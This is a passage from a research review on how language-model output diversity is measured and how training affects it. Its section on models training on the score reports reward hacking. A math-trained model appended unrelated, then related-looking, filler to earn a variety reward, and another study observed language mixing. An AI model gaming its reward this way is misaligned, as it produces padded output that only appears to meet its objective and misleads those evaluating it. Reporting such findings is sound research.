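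Comparing a model with its own earlier version removes some of these differences. Schapiro and colleagues gave five base models and their instruction-tuned versions the test that asks for ten unrelated nouns. Tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words a model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. Training can therefore improve individual answers while making the set less varied, which a developer who looked only at the score would miss. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training caused this.

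Models can also learn to favour consensus answers before any judge or reward model is involved. The comparisons of training stages showed that base models already favour many of these answers, and supervised fine-tuning can strengthen that preference. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced a stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be either less or more varied than the text they should imitate, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to that text's level of variety in both cases.

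Zhang and colleagues argue that single-answer tests give developers the wrong incentives, because they reward work on the best answer but not on alternatives. That is plausible, but a survey of benchmark papers can't confirm what drives decisions inside companies. Gwern gives two examples of companies that acted once they saw sameness as a problem. Suno, which makes a music generator, introduced a new lyrics model after its songs became full of monotonous rhymes. Midjourney added controls that let users reduce its recognisable house style. Both cases suggest that developers can restore some variety when they want to, though neither shows that benchmarks had removed it.

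### Whether averaging preferences favours the safe answer

Gwern's main argument is that research on "preference learning" mostly predicts what is popular with people in general and treats the differences between individuals as noise. Gwern points out that the researchers who introduced DPO found people disagreeing in as many as 35% of comparisons, even on simple summaries, and took this as support for replacing human raters with models instead of asking whether there is a single human preference to learn.

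Averaging ratings can hide good answers. Suppose readers fall into three equal groups, and each of three unusual poems gets a 5 from a different group and a 2 from the other two. A fourth, conventional poem gets 3.5 from everyone. The conventional poem has the highest average, 3.5 against 3, and beats each unusual poem by two votes to one. A reward model trained on either the average ratings or the pairwise votes will favour the conventional poem, although every reader prefers one of the unusual poems.

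No reader in this example dislikes rare answers, so averaging can favour the safe answer without any typicality bias. The argument does assume that people's tastes differ. Jiang and colleagues' ratings support this assumption, since their 25 raters often split over which of two answers was better.

The best reply is that broad approval may track quality. An answer that almost everyone accepts is likely to be clear, relevant and competently written, while many unusual answers are unusual because they are bad. Schapiro and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between Chatbot Arena's creative writing ranking and MMLU-Pro across about 40 models. The models voters prefer for creative writing are largely the ones that do best on a hard exam, which is difficult to explain if voters reward only blandness. Gwern also concedes that ordinary people asked to rate poems prefer those by tuned models,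 but attributes this to mode collapse itself and objects mainly that these models can produce nothing else.

However, the 0.87 comes from comparing models, while Gwern's argument is about which of its possible answers a capable model is trained to give. A strong model could win votes because it makes fewer mistakes and still give the safest of its good answers every time. Quality explains why voters reject a bad poem but not which of two good poems they prefer.

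In the example, the conventional poem is the right choice for a stranger who asks once, because it scores 3.5 while a random unusual poem averages 3. Averaging ratings does harm when the reader asks again, or when the system knows the reader's taste. In three more requests, the reader could get a poem they would rate 5, but a model trained on the average will keep returning the one rated 3.5.

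## Crediting only valid differences: quality filters and task-dependent evaluation

Although reward models may undervalue unusual answers, most diversity measures overvalue bad ones, because gibberish differs from the other answers. NoveltyBench limits this by weighting each new answer by a quality score. Some other designs discard invalid answers before counting, and some first define which differences matter for the task. All of these approaches need a person or an automated system to judge validity, and different judgments can lead to opposite conclusions.

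### Counting only programs that run

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call their measure effective semantic diversity. For K answers to one request, it is:

effective diversity = (number of different valid answers) / K

They applied it first to computer programs, because a computer can check whether programs are valid and different without a model judge. They took 108 problems from programming competitions and removed the task from each, leaving only a description of the input. In one problem, the model is told to write a function that processes lists of four real numbers, but not what the function should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test input. Two valid programs are the same if their outputs match on every test input.

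Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, and only 8 of them run, each doing something different. Its effective diversity is 8 / 32 = 0.25. A preference-trained model also writes 32 programs, and 24 of them run, but those 24 do only 12 different things, so its effective diversity is 12 / 32 = 0.375. The second model repeats itself more among its valid programs, but it gives the user more distinct working programs. An embedding measure would probably give the first model a higher score, because its 24 broken programs also differ from each other.

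The real results follow this pattern. The table compares models at later training stages with the same models after supervised fine-tuning. The figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread:

| Change from supervised fine-tuning to | Share of valid programs | Raw embedding diversity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| preference optimisation (DPO) | +0.51 | −1.52 | +0.39 |
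| reinforcement learning | +3.19 | −2.29 | +2.49 |

The two gains in the DPO row are not statistically significant. The reinforcement-learning row is clearer, but it covers only three models from the Tülu 3 series, each with three prompt formats, so it reflects one developer's training. Among valid programs, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than the fine-tuned ones. Preference training therefore narrows what these models write, but it also makes many more of their programs work.

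A program counts as valid if it runs without error, so a function that returns zero for any input qualifies, useful or not. Comparing programs by their outputs can also introduce errors. Shypula and colleagues note that a limited set of test inputs may make two different programs look the same, and they accept this because it can only lower the score. However, their software also records the type of each output, so two programs that return the same numbers count as different if one returns a list and the other a tuple (two ways of storing a sequence in Python). This raises the score.

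The measure also falls as K grows. A model that can write only five different programs scores at most 0.5 in ten attempts and 0.05 in a hundred. To compare sets of different sizes, the researchers use the share of pairs that differ. As printed, this formula gives full credit to a pair in which one program works and the other crashes. If 16 of 32 programs are copies of one working program and the other 16 crash, 256 of the 496 pairs count as different. The set scores 0.52, although it contains only one distinct working program. The researchers needed the formula to compare valid programs, where this problem can't arise, but it would distort scores for whole sets.

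### Quality and difference in stories

No program can check a story, so for 100 creative writing prompts GPT-4.1 mini decides both parts. It gives each story a quality q from 0 to 1 and each pair of stories a similarity s from 0 to 1. The score for a pair is:

effective difference = q₁ × q₂ × (1 − s)

Two good stories (quality 0.9 each) that are fairly alike (similarity 0.7) score 0.81 × 0.3 = 0.24. Two mediocre stories (quality 0.5 each) that are much less alike (similarity 0.3) score 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.18. Weak stories still earn some credit because there is no minimum quality score.

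The paper's appendix gives the scores for each model. These are averages over the three prompt formats for five versions of Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version | Quality | Raw diversity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |
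| Meta's own Instruct version | 29 | 51 | 4.0 |

Raw diversity falls by more than half from the base model to the finished Tülu 3, while effective diversity doubles. All of the gain in effective diversity comes from supervised fine-tuning, and it stays level through the later stages. The 70-billion-parameter version is similar, with effective diversity of 19.4 after fine-tuning, 18.5 after DPO and 18.1 after reinforcement learning. The paper's statistical summary reports a large, significant advantage for preference-trained models over fine-tuned ones on stories, but its own figures for Tülu 3 don't support that.

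The formula also counts quality twice, once for each story in the pair. Multiplying raw diversity by average quality only once gives about 0.34 for the fine-tuned Tülu 3 and 0.28 after DPO, which would put the fine-tuned model clearly ahead. The idea of effective diversity doesn't determine how heavily to weight quality, so the result of a close comparison like this one can depend on that choice.

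The last row raises doubts about the judge, GPT-4.1 mini. It rated Meta's finished assistant below the base model for quality, whereas the reward model that Wang and colleagues used gave the tuned Llama 3 8B about six times the base model's score. The two studies used different tasks and model releases, but such a large reversal suggests that GPT-4.1 mini's ratings partly reflected something other than the quality of the stories.

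### Letting the task decide what should vary

A filter for validity doesn't say which differences between valid answers are useful. The number 196 has nine divisors, and every answer to that question should be nine. The explanations can still differ, since one can list the divisors or factor 196 into 2² × 7² and multiply 3 by 3. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, therefore sort requests into eight categories and define a useful difference separately for each:

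| Category | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | the answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | the option drawn |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | the method |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a room for comfort and low energy use. | the solution or method |
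| Factual explanation | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | the factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | tone, genre, structure and similar elements |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | the viewpoint |

The first example shows how easily a question can be put in the wrong category. Mexico is the largest Spanish-speaking country by population and Argentina is the largest by area, so a system that gives only one answer would hide an ambiguity the user may not have noticed.

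A request can also belong in several categories at once. Answers to the question about managing chronic pain, for example, should give the same drug facts but different treatments. Dhingra points out that a model can give different answers on different occasions or set out several views within one answer. Current models tend to do the second. Five balanced overviews of the same views would probably count as one answer in this scheme, even if each served its reader well.

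### What people count as different

To test the categories, Jain and colleagues had 22 annotators judge 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or different. Eleven saw the definition for the relevant category, while the other eleven decided only whether a user would find the difference meaningful. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90, so the definitions mostly match people's own sense of which differences are meaningful. The test did not cover problems with one solution, the category that best illustrates the approach, because several annotators said they lacked the mathematics to follow the answers.

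The researchers then compared several measures with the majority vote of the group that had not seen the definitions:

| Measure | All pairs | Several correct answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three model judges using the definitions | 0.90–0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.87 |
| Embeddings | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| NoveltyBench's classifier | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

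The 0.13 figure is a concern for NoveltyBench because naming one of several correct answers is among its simplest tasks. However, each category has only 15 pairs, so a few errors can change a figure a lot. On creative writing, two of the three judges did worse than embeddings, and people agreed with each other least.

The overall result probably overstates how well the judges perform. Before starting, all annotators saw eight worked examples, and the researchers used only labels on which two authors and all the model judges had agreed. Two-thirds of the pairs also came from prompts designed to produce clear differences, and such pairs are easier to judge than two similar stories.

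### Asking for the right kind of variety

The categories can also improve how a model generates answers. The model first classifies the request, then receives an instruction that fits the category. For a mathematics problem, the follow-up begins "Can you solve the problem using a different strategy?" For a story, the instruction is to change the tone, genre, point of view or another creative element. The researchers tested these instructions both by requesting five answers at once and by requesting another answer with the earlier ones in view. They compared both methods with general requests for "different" responses, using 344 prompts and five models.

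On questions with one correct answer, the general requests did harm because five responses contained about two different answers. With the task-specific instruction, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave only one. On mathematics problems, the general requests did not produce different methods, while the specific instructions produced two or three. The specific instructions also produced more varied stories, advice, explanations and designs. They made no significant difference when the prompt asked for one of several correct answers or a random choice, presumably because the meaning of "different" is already clear in those tasks.

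A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. One of the paper's examples asks which project won the 2014 ACM Software System Award, and the two answers shown are Apache Hadoop and Eclipse. Both are wrong, because the winner was Mach, an operating-system kernel. A model that answered Hadoop five times would get the ideal consistency score, while two conflicting answers would at least give the user a reason to doubt them. Jain and colleagues checked accuracy separately and found that their method often kept it level and sometimes raised it, so the instruction doesn't seem to cause such errors, though it may make them harder to notice.

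The first step also introduces errors. The three commercial models chose the right category for 82% to 86% of prompts, but Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 56% and Mistral 7B for 46%. A wrong category leads to a wrong instruction, such as one to give different answers to a factual question.

The counting method can also hide differences. A judge compares every pair among the five answers, and the software merges all answers connected by a chain of matches. An answer such as "RAV4 or CR-V" can match both a RAV4 recommendation and a CR-V recommendation, which puts all three in one group. Five different answers require ten comparisons. If the judge had a 5% chance of wrongly matching each pair, the chance of at least one false merger would be about 40%.

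### Whether variety costs quality

Jain and colleagues argue that the often-reported trade-off between diversity and quality may come from measuring both badly. When they measured GPT-4o's diversity by vocabulary and its quality with a reward model, quality fell sharply as diversity rose. The drop nearly disappeared when they used the task-specific judges for diversity and checklists for quality. For each prompt, a model judge writes a checklist of up to five yes-or-no questions, then scores each answer from 1 to 5.

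This comparison changes both measures at once, and the checklist may be too easy to satisfy. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checklist for a short love poem requires that the answer be a poem, be about love and have four lines. Any four-line love poem passes, however dull, so the scores can't fall when the poems get worse. The reward model might penalise unfamiliar poems unfairly, but it can distinguish good poems from bad ones. Human ratings of the same answers would show which measure is more accurate.

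A checklist can also be too strict. For the equation 2⁸ = 4ˣ, one item on Claude 4 Sonnet's checklist is whether the answer rewrites both sides with the same base. The paper's example of a usefully different solution takes logarithms instead, so it would fail that item. A checklist that describes the usual method penalizes the variety requested in the new instructions.

The negative effect was small for all five models but more noticeable for the two open-weight ones, Llama and Mistral. One reason may be that they classified poorly.

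### Dice, coins and stated distributions

For random choices, the number of different answers is the wrong target, as it was for NoveltyBench's die rolls. Jain and colleagues' scoring treats five different faces in five rolls as the best result, though a fair six-sided die gives that only 9% of the time. One of their instructions also tells the model to choose a different option each time, so a model that followed it perfectly would not be simulating a fair die.

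Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, define the task as matching a stated distribution over many separate requests. If P is the distribution of the model's choices, Q the requested one and M the average of the two, they measure the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P / M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q / M)

The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical. Suppose a model is asked for 30% heads and 70% tails but always answers tails. M is then 15% heads and 85% tails, and the divergence is ½ × 0.1625 + ½ × 0.0720 = 0.1173. GPT-4o had this score in all ten runs of 100 flips, so it must have answered tails all 1,000 times.

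Their remedy is to prompt the model to write a random string and then turn it into a choice. For example, the characters k, 7 and Q have the codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If remainders 0 to 2 mean heads and 3 to 9 mean tails, the answer is tails. DeepSeek-R1 often used this method without being told to, and tended to use a more elaborate calculation for uneven distributions.

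These are some of the divergences, multiplied by 1,000:

| | Fair coin | 30/70 coin | Nine options, one at 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain request | 15.6 | 117.3 | 290.3 |
| GPT-4o, random string | 4.4 | 9.6 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, plain request | 36.1 | 69.6 | 138.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, random string | 3.0 | 1.5 | 18.1 |
| Pseudo-random number generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 13.7 |

The last row is the baseline, since even perfect draws rarely match a distribution exactly in 100 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 comes close to it.

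The method works even though models are poor at writing random strings, because adding up many characters evens out their biases. Misaki and Akiba prove a bound for the case in which the characters are independent and the number of options m is a prime. If d is each character's distance from an even distribution after division by m, the gap that remains in the long run is at most:

½ × √(m − 1) × (2d)ⁿ

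Here n is the length of the string. With three options, ten characters and d = 0.3, the bound is 0.707 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.004. If d is 0.5 or more, a longer string gives no guarantee. A model can also use only the first character of the string, which brings the bias back, and models below about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong.

This test needs no judge to decide validity, because the request itself names the options and their probabilities. It is therefore unusually reliable, but it can't be extended to requests for metaphors, which don't specify how often each metaphor should appear. For open-ended requests, the researchers returned to NoveltyBench. On its WildChat questions, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.39 distinct answers out of eight when told to be diverse and 5.25 when told to start from a random string. Utility also rose, from 4.08 to 4.86, so the extra answers were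 not mostly bad.

### New numbers in the same exercise

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) combined a quality filter with task-specific categories and found that ordinary diversity scores could still mislead. The study compared six models with human authors at writing mathematics problems and commenting on student essays. The human work consisted of 1,477 problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers.

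Before measuring diversity, the researchers removed unacceptable material, applying the same rules to work by people and by models. A problem had to be clear, solvable and relevant to the unit, and a comment had to be clear, accurate and relevant. Three small language models voted on each item. The researchers reviewed all 1,616 mathematics problems with split votes and overturned the majority in 26% of them. The essay comments had 37,056 split votes, too many to review by hand, so Claude Sonnet 5 decided those. The researchers checked 5,000 cases in which it had overruled the majority and agreed with it in 96%. Items that all three small models wrongly accepted would have passed without review.

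The researchers also replaced names, numbers and variables with neutral labels, because changing a number can make an old exercise look new. Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled what students had to do in each problem. Its labels matched human labels on 88 of 100 sampled problems.

| Source of mathematics problems | Share that ask students to compute something |
|---|---|
| Human authors | 49% |
| Models, plain request | 81% |
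| Models, prompts designed for diversity | 64% |

With the diversity prompts, tasks such as analysing a mistake, connecting two representations or creating a model stayed as rare as before across the models tested. The usual scores miss this and suggest that the prompts had solved the problem for at least one model. The prompts lowered the mean embedding similarity of Gemini 3.5 Flash's problems from 0.536 to 0.342, just below the 0.347 for human-written problems, and the two were still level when names and numbers were masked. Much of the new vocabulary appeared in the few problems that asked for interpretation or evaluation, which together remained under 5% of the total.

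Further training changed even less. Supervised fine-tuning or DPO on the human examples improved two small open models' diversity scores on average, but computing and constructing still made up 96% of their problems, the same share as with plain requests. The training also made some output worse, and only 76% of Llama 3.1 8B's problems were solvable after DPO.

In Tan and colleagues' results, the diversity prompts cut the share of computing problems from 81% to 64%, which is closer to the human share, and slightly reduced the share of essay comments that ask for mechanical fixes. The output remained concentrated in common practices, but these two figures do not support the paper's summary that it became more concentrated as diversity scores improved.

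The human comparison is limited because all its mathematics problems come from one curriculum, and the researchers left out those that needed an image or a table. Such problems often ask students to interpret or connect representations, so plain computation may make up less than 49% of the full curriculum. The human share is also not a target in itself, and the researchers consider human teaching materials too narrow as well.

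### Surprise weighted by coherence

Model judges decide validity in most of these designs. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, replace them with the probabilities of a base model. If a set of answers is repetitive, a model that has read all but one of them should find the last one easy to predict. If the set is varied, the last answer should still be surprising. Random characters are surprising too, so the score also includes a term for how plausible each answer is on its own:

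D = C × aₙ, where C = 2^(−h)

Here h is the average surprise of an answer read alone, in bits per byte (roughly per letter of English), and aₙ is the surprise of the last answer after the model has read the rest, averaged over different orderings of the answers. Suppose ordinary answers have h = 1, so C is 0.5. If they are near-copies and aₙ falls to 0.05, the score is 0.025. If reading the others helps the model predict the last answer only slightly and aₙ is 0.8, the score is 0.4. Random text with h = 6 has C = 0.016, so it scores 0.09 even if aₙ is also 6.

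Over most of the usual range, more unusual prose raises the score, but very unusual prose lowers it, whether or not the answers are good. If the answers have nothing in common, aₙ equals h and the score is h × 2^(−h), which rises until h is 1.44 and then falls. Two equally varied sets can therefore score differently just because one uses more predictable prose.

In tests on artificial sets, the measure suppressed pure noise. But with Qwen2.5-3B as the base model, scrambled answers built on a few templates scored higher (0.29) than readable answers of a few kinds (0.19). With the older GPT-2, the readable answers scored higher, as intended (0.26 against 0.19). The measure correctly sorted up to 85% of Tevet and Berant's human-written sets, against 90% for Sentence-BERT embeddings, and it trailed them by more on other tasks. Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing its results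 on this benchmark, so even these figures may be slightly optimistic.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, use probabilities to check relevance instead of plausibility. With the two parts weighted equally, their score for an answer x to a request z is:

log p(z | x) − log p(x | z)

The first term is high if a model could guess the request from the answer, and the second rewards answers to which the model assigns low probability. Fluent text on another subject scores low on the first term, whereas Khoriaty and colleagues' coherence term may not penalize it. However, an answer that repeats the request would score high on the first term, and so might a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, since its working reveals the question. The score also rates each answer separately, so a model that always gave the same unusual answer would do well.

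Conclusions about how training affects diversity can reverse depending on what counts as valid. Khoriaty and colleagues scored the diversity of OLMo 2 7B's answers to everyday requests at four stages of training. The score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. But in the story test by Shypula and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had about half the effective diversity of the Tülu 3 models built on it.

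The standard differs, as do the models and requests. A base model often continues a request as if it were part of a web page, which can produce fluent text that doesn't answer anything. Such text scores as plausible under another base model, so it still counts toward variety, but a judge of stories marks it down. Khoriaty and colleagues have published all their answers, so other researchers could grade the same texts for quality and see whether the order reverses.

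## How the measures score a repetitive, a random and a distinctive model

An invented example makes it easier to see what each measure rewards. Suppose researchers have asked many models to "Name a tree" and collected 100 answers: 90 oaks, 6 maples, 3 willows and 1 ginkgo. Four new models then answer four times each:

- A always says oak.
- B always says ginkgo.
- C says oak, maple, willow and ginkgo, once each.
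- D says hammer, Tuesday, Paris and barometer.

Assume that a perfect judge gives every tree a quality of 10 and everything else a 1. These are the results for NoveltyBench's two scores, with a patience of 0.8, and for the census's surprisal:

| | A (oak) | B (ginkgo) | C (four trees) | D (no trees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers in four | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Utility (out of 10) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 10 | 1 |
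| Mean surprisal (bits) | 0.19 | 5.70 | 3.62 | 6.75 |

For utility, the scaling fraction is 0.2 / (1 − 0.8⁴) = 0.339, so a set of one perfect answer and three repeats scores 3.39. The surprisal pool has 100 answers naming four different trees, so oak scores −log₂(91 / 104) = 0.19 bits and ginkgo scores −log₂(2 / 104) = 5.70 bits. D adds four new words, which raises the denominator to 108, so each of its answers scores −log₂(1 / 108) = 6.75 bits.

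Counting distinct answers doesn't distinguish C from D. Utility does, but it scores B no higher than A because it compares a model's answers only with each other. Surprisal separates A from B but ranks D, the random model, first. Embedding similarity would give a cosine of 1 between answers within A and within B, and would probably rate D as more varied than C, since C's four trees are closer in meaning than D's "hammer" and "Tuesday".

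### Checking validity before rarity

One remedy is to discard the invalid answers and average the surprisal of the rest. D then drops out, and the remaining models rank B (5.70), C (3.62), A (0.19). Of the scores tried here, only this one ranks an unusual tree above the usual one without also rewarding noise. This inference is based on four made-up models and assumes a perfect judge, so it shows what the combined score would reward but not how well it would work on real answers.

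B has a higher combined score than C, even though C names four trees and B names only one. The combined score measures how distinctive the answers are, so it has to be reported with the number of distinct valid answers and the share of answers that are valid. A model that said ginkgo once and gave three non-trees would tie with B if invalid answers were excluded. Counting them as zero would cut that model's score to 1.43 bits, which is still far above A's, even though all of A's answers are valid.

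A strict check is safer than blending quality and rarity into one number:

| Way of combining | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality + surprisal | 10.2 | 15.7 | 13.6 | 7.8 |
| Quality + 10 × surprisal | 11.9 | 67.0 | 46.2 | 68.5 |
| (Quality / 10) × surprisal | 0.19 | 5.70 | 3.62 | 0.68 |

With a weight of 10, the noise ranks first. Multiplying avoids that but still ranks D's four non-trees above A's four oaks, because a tenth of D's surprisal is greater than A's full surprisal.

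Real training runs are also sensitive to the weight. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that trains one model to answer under six numbered roles. An answer earns credit for differing from the other five only if a reward model scores it above a threshold. When the researchers replaced this threshold with a weighted sum, a weight of 1 raised diversity modestly. Weights of 10 and 100 raised it much more, but made the model less accurate on general tests when it answered under the roles. Training for diversity alone produced the highest diversity scores, but accuracy under the roles collapsed.

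With the threshold in place, the trained model named 40 different shades of blue when asked for one 100 times, a question much like the tree example. The original Qwen3-8B named 18. But the threshold doesn't guarantee quality. In a version that reasons before answering, the average embedding distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, while the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. In the version without reasoning, both rose. The threshold is relative to the worst of five replies from the original model, so an answer below that model's average may still pass.

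### Rare compared with what

Surprisal compares an answer with other models' answers, and a different comparison can reverse the ranking. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, combine correctness with rarity among a model's own attempts. During training, the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and a judge groups them by strategy. Each attempt's training signal is:

(reward − group average) / (group spread) × 1 / f^α

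Here f is the number of attempts that share the strategy, and α, from 0 to 1, sets how much rarity counts. When α is 1, a correct solution whose strategy appears only once in the group gets three times the signal of one whose strategy appears three times.

The method helped on hard problems. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on AIME, an American mathematics contest, and averaged its chance of finding at least one correct solution across different numbers of attempts, up to 64. The average was 0.160 with their method and 0.116 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

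By this standard, C's answers are rare and B's are not, since B repeats itself. However, the method would teach these models nothing. When every attempt is correct, each reward equals the group average, so the training signal is zero no matter how rare the answer is. The method suits hard problems, where some attempts fail, better than open-ended questions that a model can always answer validly.

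*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers with its training data. Originality is the share of an answer's word sequences that never occur in that data, and the score is the harmonic mean of originality and quality. An answer with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores only 0.18, while one with 0.5 for each scores 0.5, so random text gains little from its originality. As OLMo-7B's temperature rose from 0.5 to 2, originality kept rising, but the combined score rose and then fell as quality dropped.

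This score can detect copying from the training data, but not different models converging on the same idea. If every model compared time to a river in different words, each sentence could still be original relative to the training data.

The score would change again with a human comparison pool. In the American norms that Parikh used, 31% of people named an oak first, so an oak would score about 1.7 bits instead of 0.19. Researchers who publish a rarity score therefore need to name the comparison pool.

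### A check that prefers common answers

The example assumed a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly rejected ginkgo, B, the most distinctive valid model, would drop out of the ranking along with D, and C would lead with 2.93 bits from its three remaining trees. Such errors probably affect rare answers most, because few models name doubtful members of a category, such as bamboo for a tree.

Some evidence suggests that real judges lean this way. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists bandwagon bias among the known faults of model judges, which sometimes favour answers that match majority opinion even when those answers are no better. In its tests on 1,000 examples, judges that reasoned before deciding were more robust to this and the other biases it covered. Majority opinion is not quite the same as the most common answer in a pool of model replies, so this evidence only suggests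 that a validity check might reject ginkgo more often than oak.

*Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,375 human essays and 1,000 AI-written ones on two topics by multiplying a measure of originality by a measure of quality. Essays with higher quality scores tended to make less unusual claims (the correlation between quality and claim rarity was −0.67). The AI essays averaged 0.998 out of 1 for quality but only 0.037 for claim rarity, compared with 0.170 for the human essays. A strict quality threshold would therefore keep nearly all the AI essays and tend to remove essays with unusual claims.

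The correlation doesn't prove that the quality score is biased. Inoshita and colleagues call a claim rare if its embedding is far from its nearest neighbours, so a muddled claim can count as rare, and a muddled essay deserves a low mark. For one-word answers, researchers could test the check directly by comparing how often it accepts common and obscure trees from a botanical list.

### When models train on the score

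Even with a perfect check, a higher score doesn't mean a better answer. Ginkgo is no better than oak as an answer to "Name a tree", and may be worse for someone who wants a familiar example for a child. Parikh warns that surprisal is not desirable where there is a right answer or where people mostly agree.

Training for difference can also just replace one favourite with another. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained models to recommend a city to visit, then asked each one 100 times:

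| Trained on | Cities recommended | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| quality and average pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 3.0 |
| quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 4.6 |

Average distance can be high when the answers form two groups that are far apart, which is roughly what the second model produced. The determinant is a single number computed from all the similarities in the set. It approaches zero if any two answers are nearly identical, so it is harder to score well by repeating a few favourites. Both kinds of training almost eliminated Tokyo from the answers. The second model never named it, and the third named it once.

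Chen and colleagues also trained a model on grade-school math problems, rewarding it for correct final answers and varied responses. The model learned to exploit these rewards by solving the problem first, which earned the reward for correctness, and then adding unrelated material for variety. For example, after working out that Gretchen has 110 coins, it went on to an exam question about powers of five.

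The researchers tried to fix this by giving less credit for variety when a response was unlike the question. The model then added material that looked related, such as a problem about walking Bobby's dog after its answer to a question about Bobby's lunch breaks. This did not happen when a reward model assessed the whole response. A validity check therefore has to cover all the text that can earn credit for being different. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports a similar trick, mixing languages, and adds a penalty for it.

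One-word answers can't be padded, but a developer could still train a model to give rare answers to the census's 96 public requests. The model's score would then rise even if its answers to other requests stayed as conventional as before. Keeping some requests private would make this harder.

The score would also lose its meaning if many developers did the same. If half of the 90 oaks in the pool became ginkgos, B's surprisal would fall from 5.70 bits to 1.15, although B had not changed. Oak's would then be slightly higher, at 1.18. Parikh predicts that models released after the census will give more varied answers than the earlier trend implies. If they do, the census alone could not show whether the models had become more varied in general or only on the test.

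### One model and a population of models

B never varies, yet it widens what users see if they consult several models. Adding each model's four answers to the original 100 shows this. The effective number of answers in the pool starts at 1.51 and changes as follows:

| Model added | Effective number of answers in the pool |
|---|---|
| A | 1.50 |
| B | 1.71 |
| C | 1.65 |
| D | 1.85 |

B adds slightly more than C, because one of C's four answers is another oak. D adds the most, so scores for a whole pool need a validity check just as scores for one model do.

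Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of two forests with the same 50 species. In the first, every small plot contains all 50, while in the second, each small plot contains only one species.

The same applies when models name trees. In one group of four models, each model always names a different tree from the others. In a second group, each model picks at random from the same four trees. The combined pool of answers is equally varied in both groups, but asking one model again brings new trees only in the second. Asking each model once always gives four different trees in the first group, but an average of only 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴) ≈ 2.7 in the second.

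A developer can therefore vary a model's answers to make it more useful to someone who asks it repeatedly, or give it a usual answer that differs from other models' to widen the choice across the industry. A market of models like B would resemble the crowd in Zhang and colleagues' car example. No single score measures both kinds of variety, so researchers should report the variety within each model separately from the variety of the pool.

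### What each measure detects and misses

| Measure | Detects | Misses | Can be fooled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding similarity | answers close in topic and wording | whether two answers share an idea | padding, off-topic text, a shared writing style |
| Number of distinct answers | repetition by one model | poor quality, agreement with other models | noise, errors in deciding which answers match |
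| Utility | repetition and poor answers by one model | agreement with other models | a reward model's taste in style |
| Surprisal | answers that other models seldom give | invalid answers, repetition by one model | noise, rare answers learned for the test |
| Surprisal after a validity check | valid answers that other models seldom give | repetition by one model, whether a rare answer is any better | a check that prefers common answers, rare answers learned for the test |
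| Effective number of valid answers in a pool | the variety that several models offer together | how much variety a user of one model sees | a few models that supply most of the rare answers |
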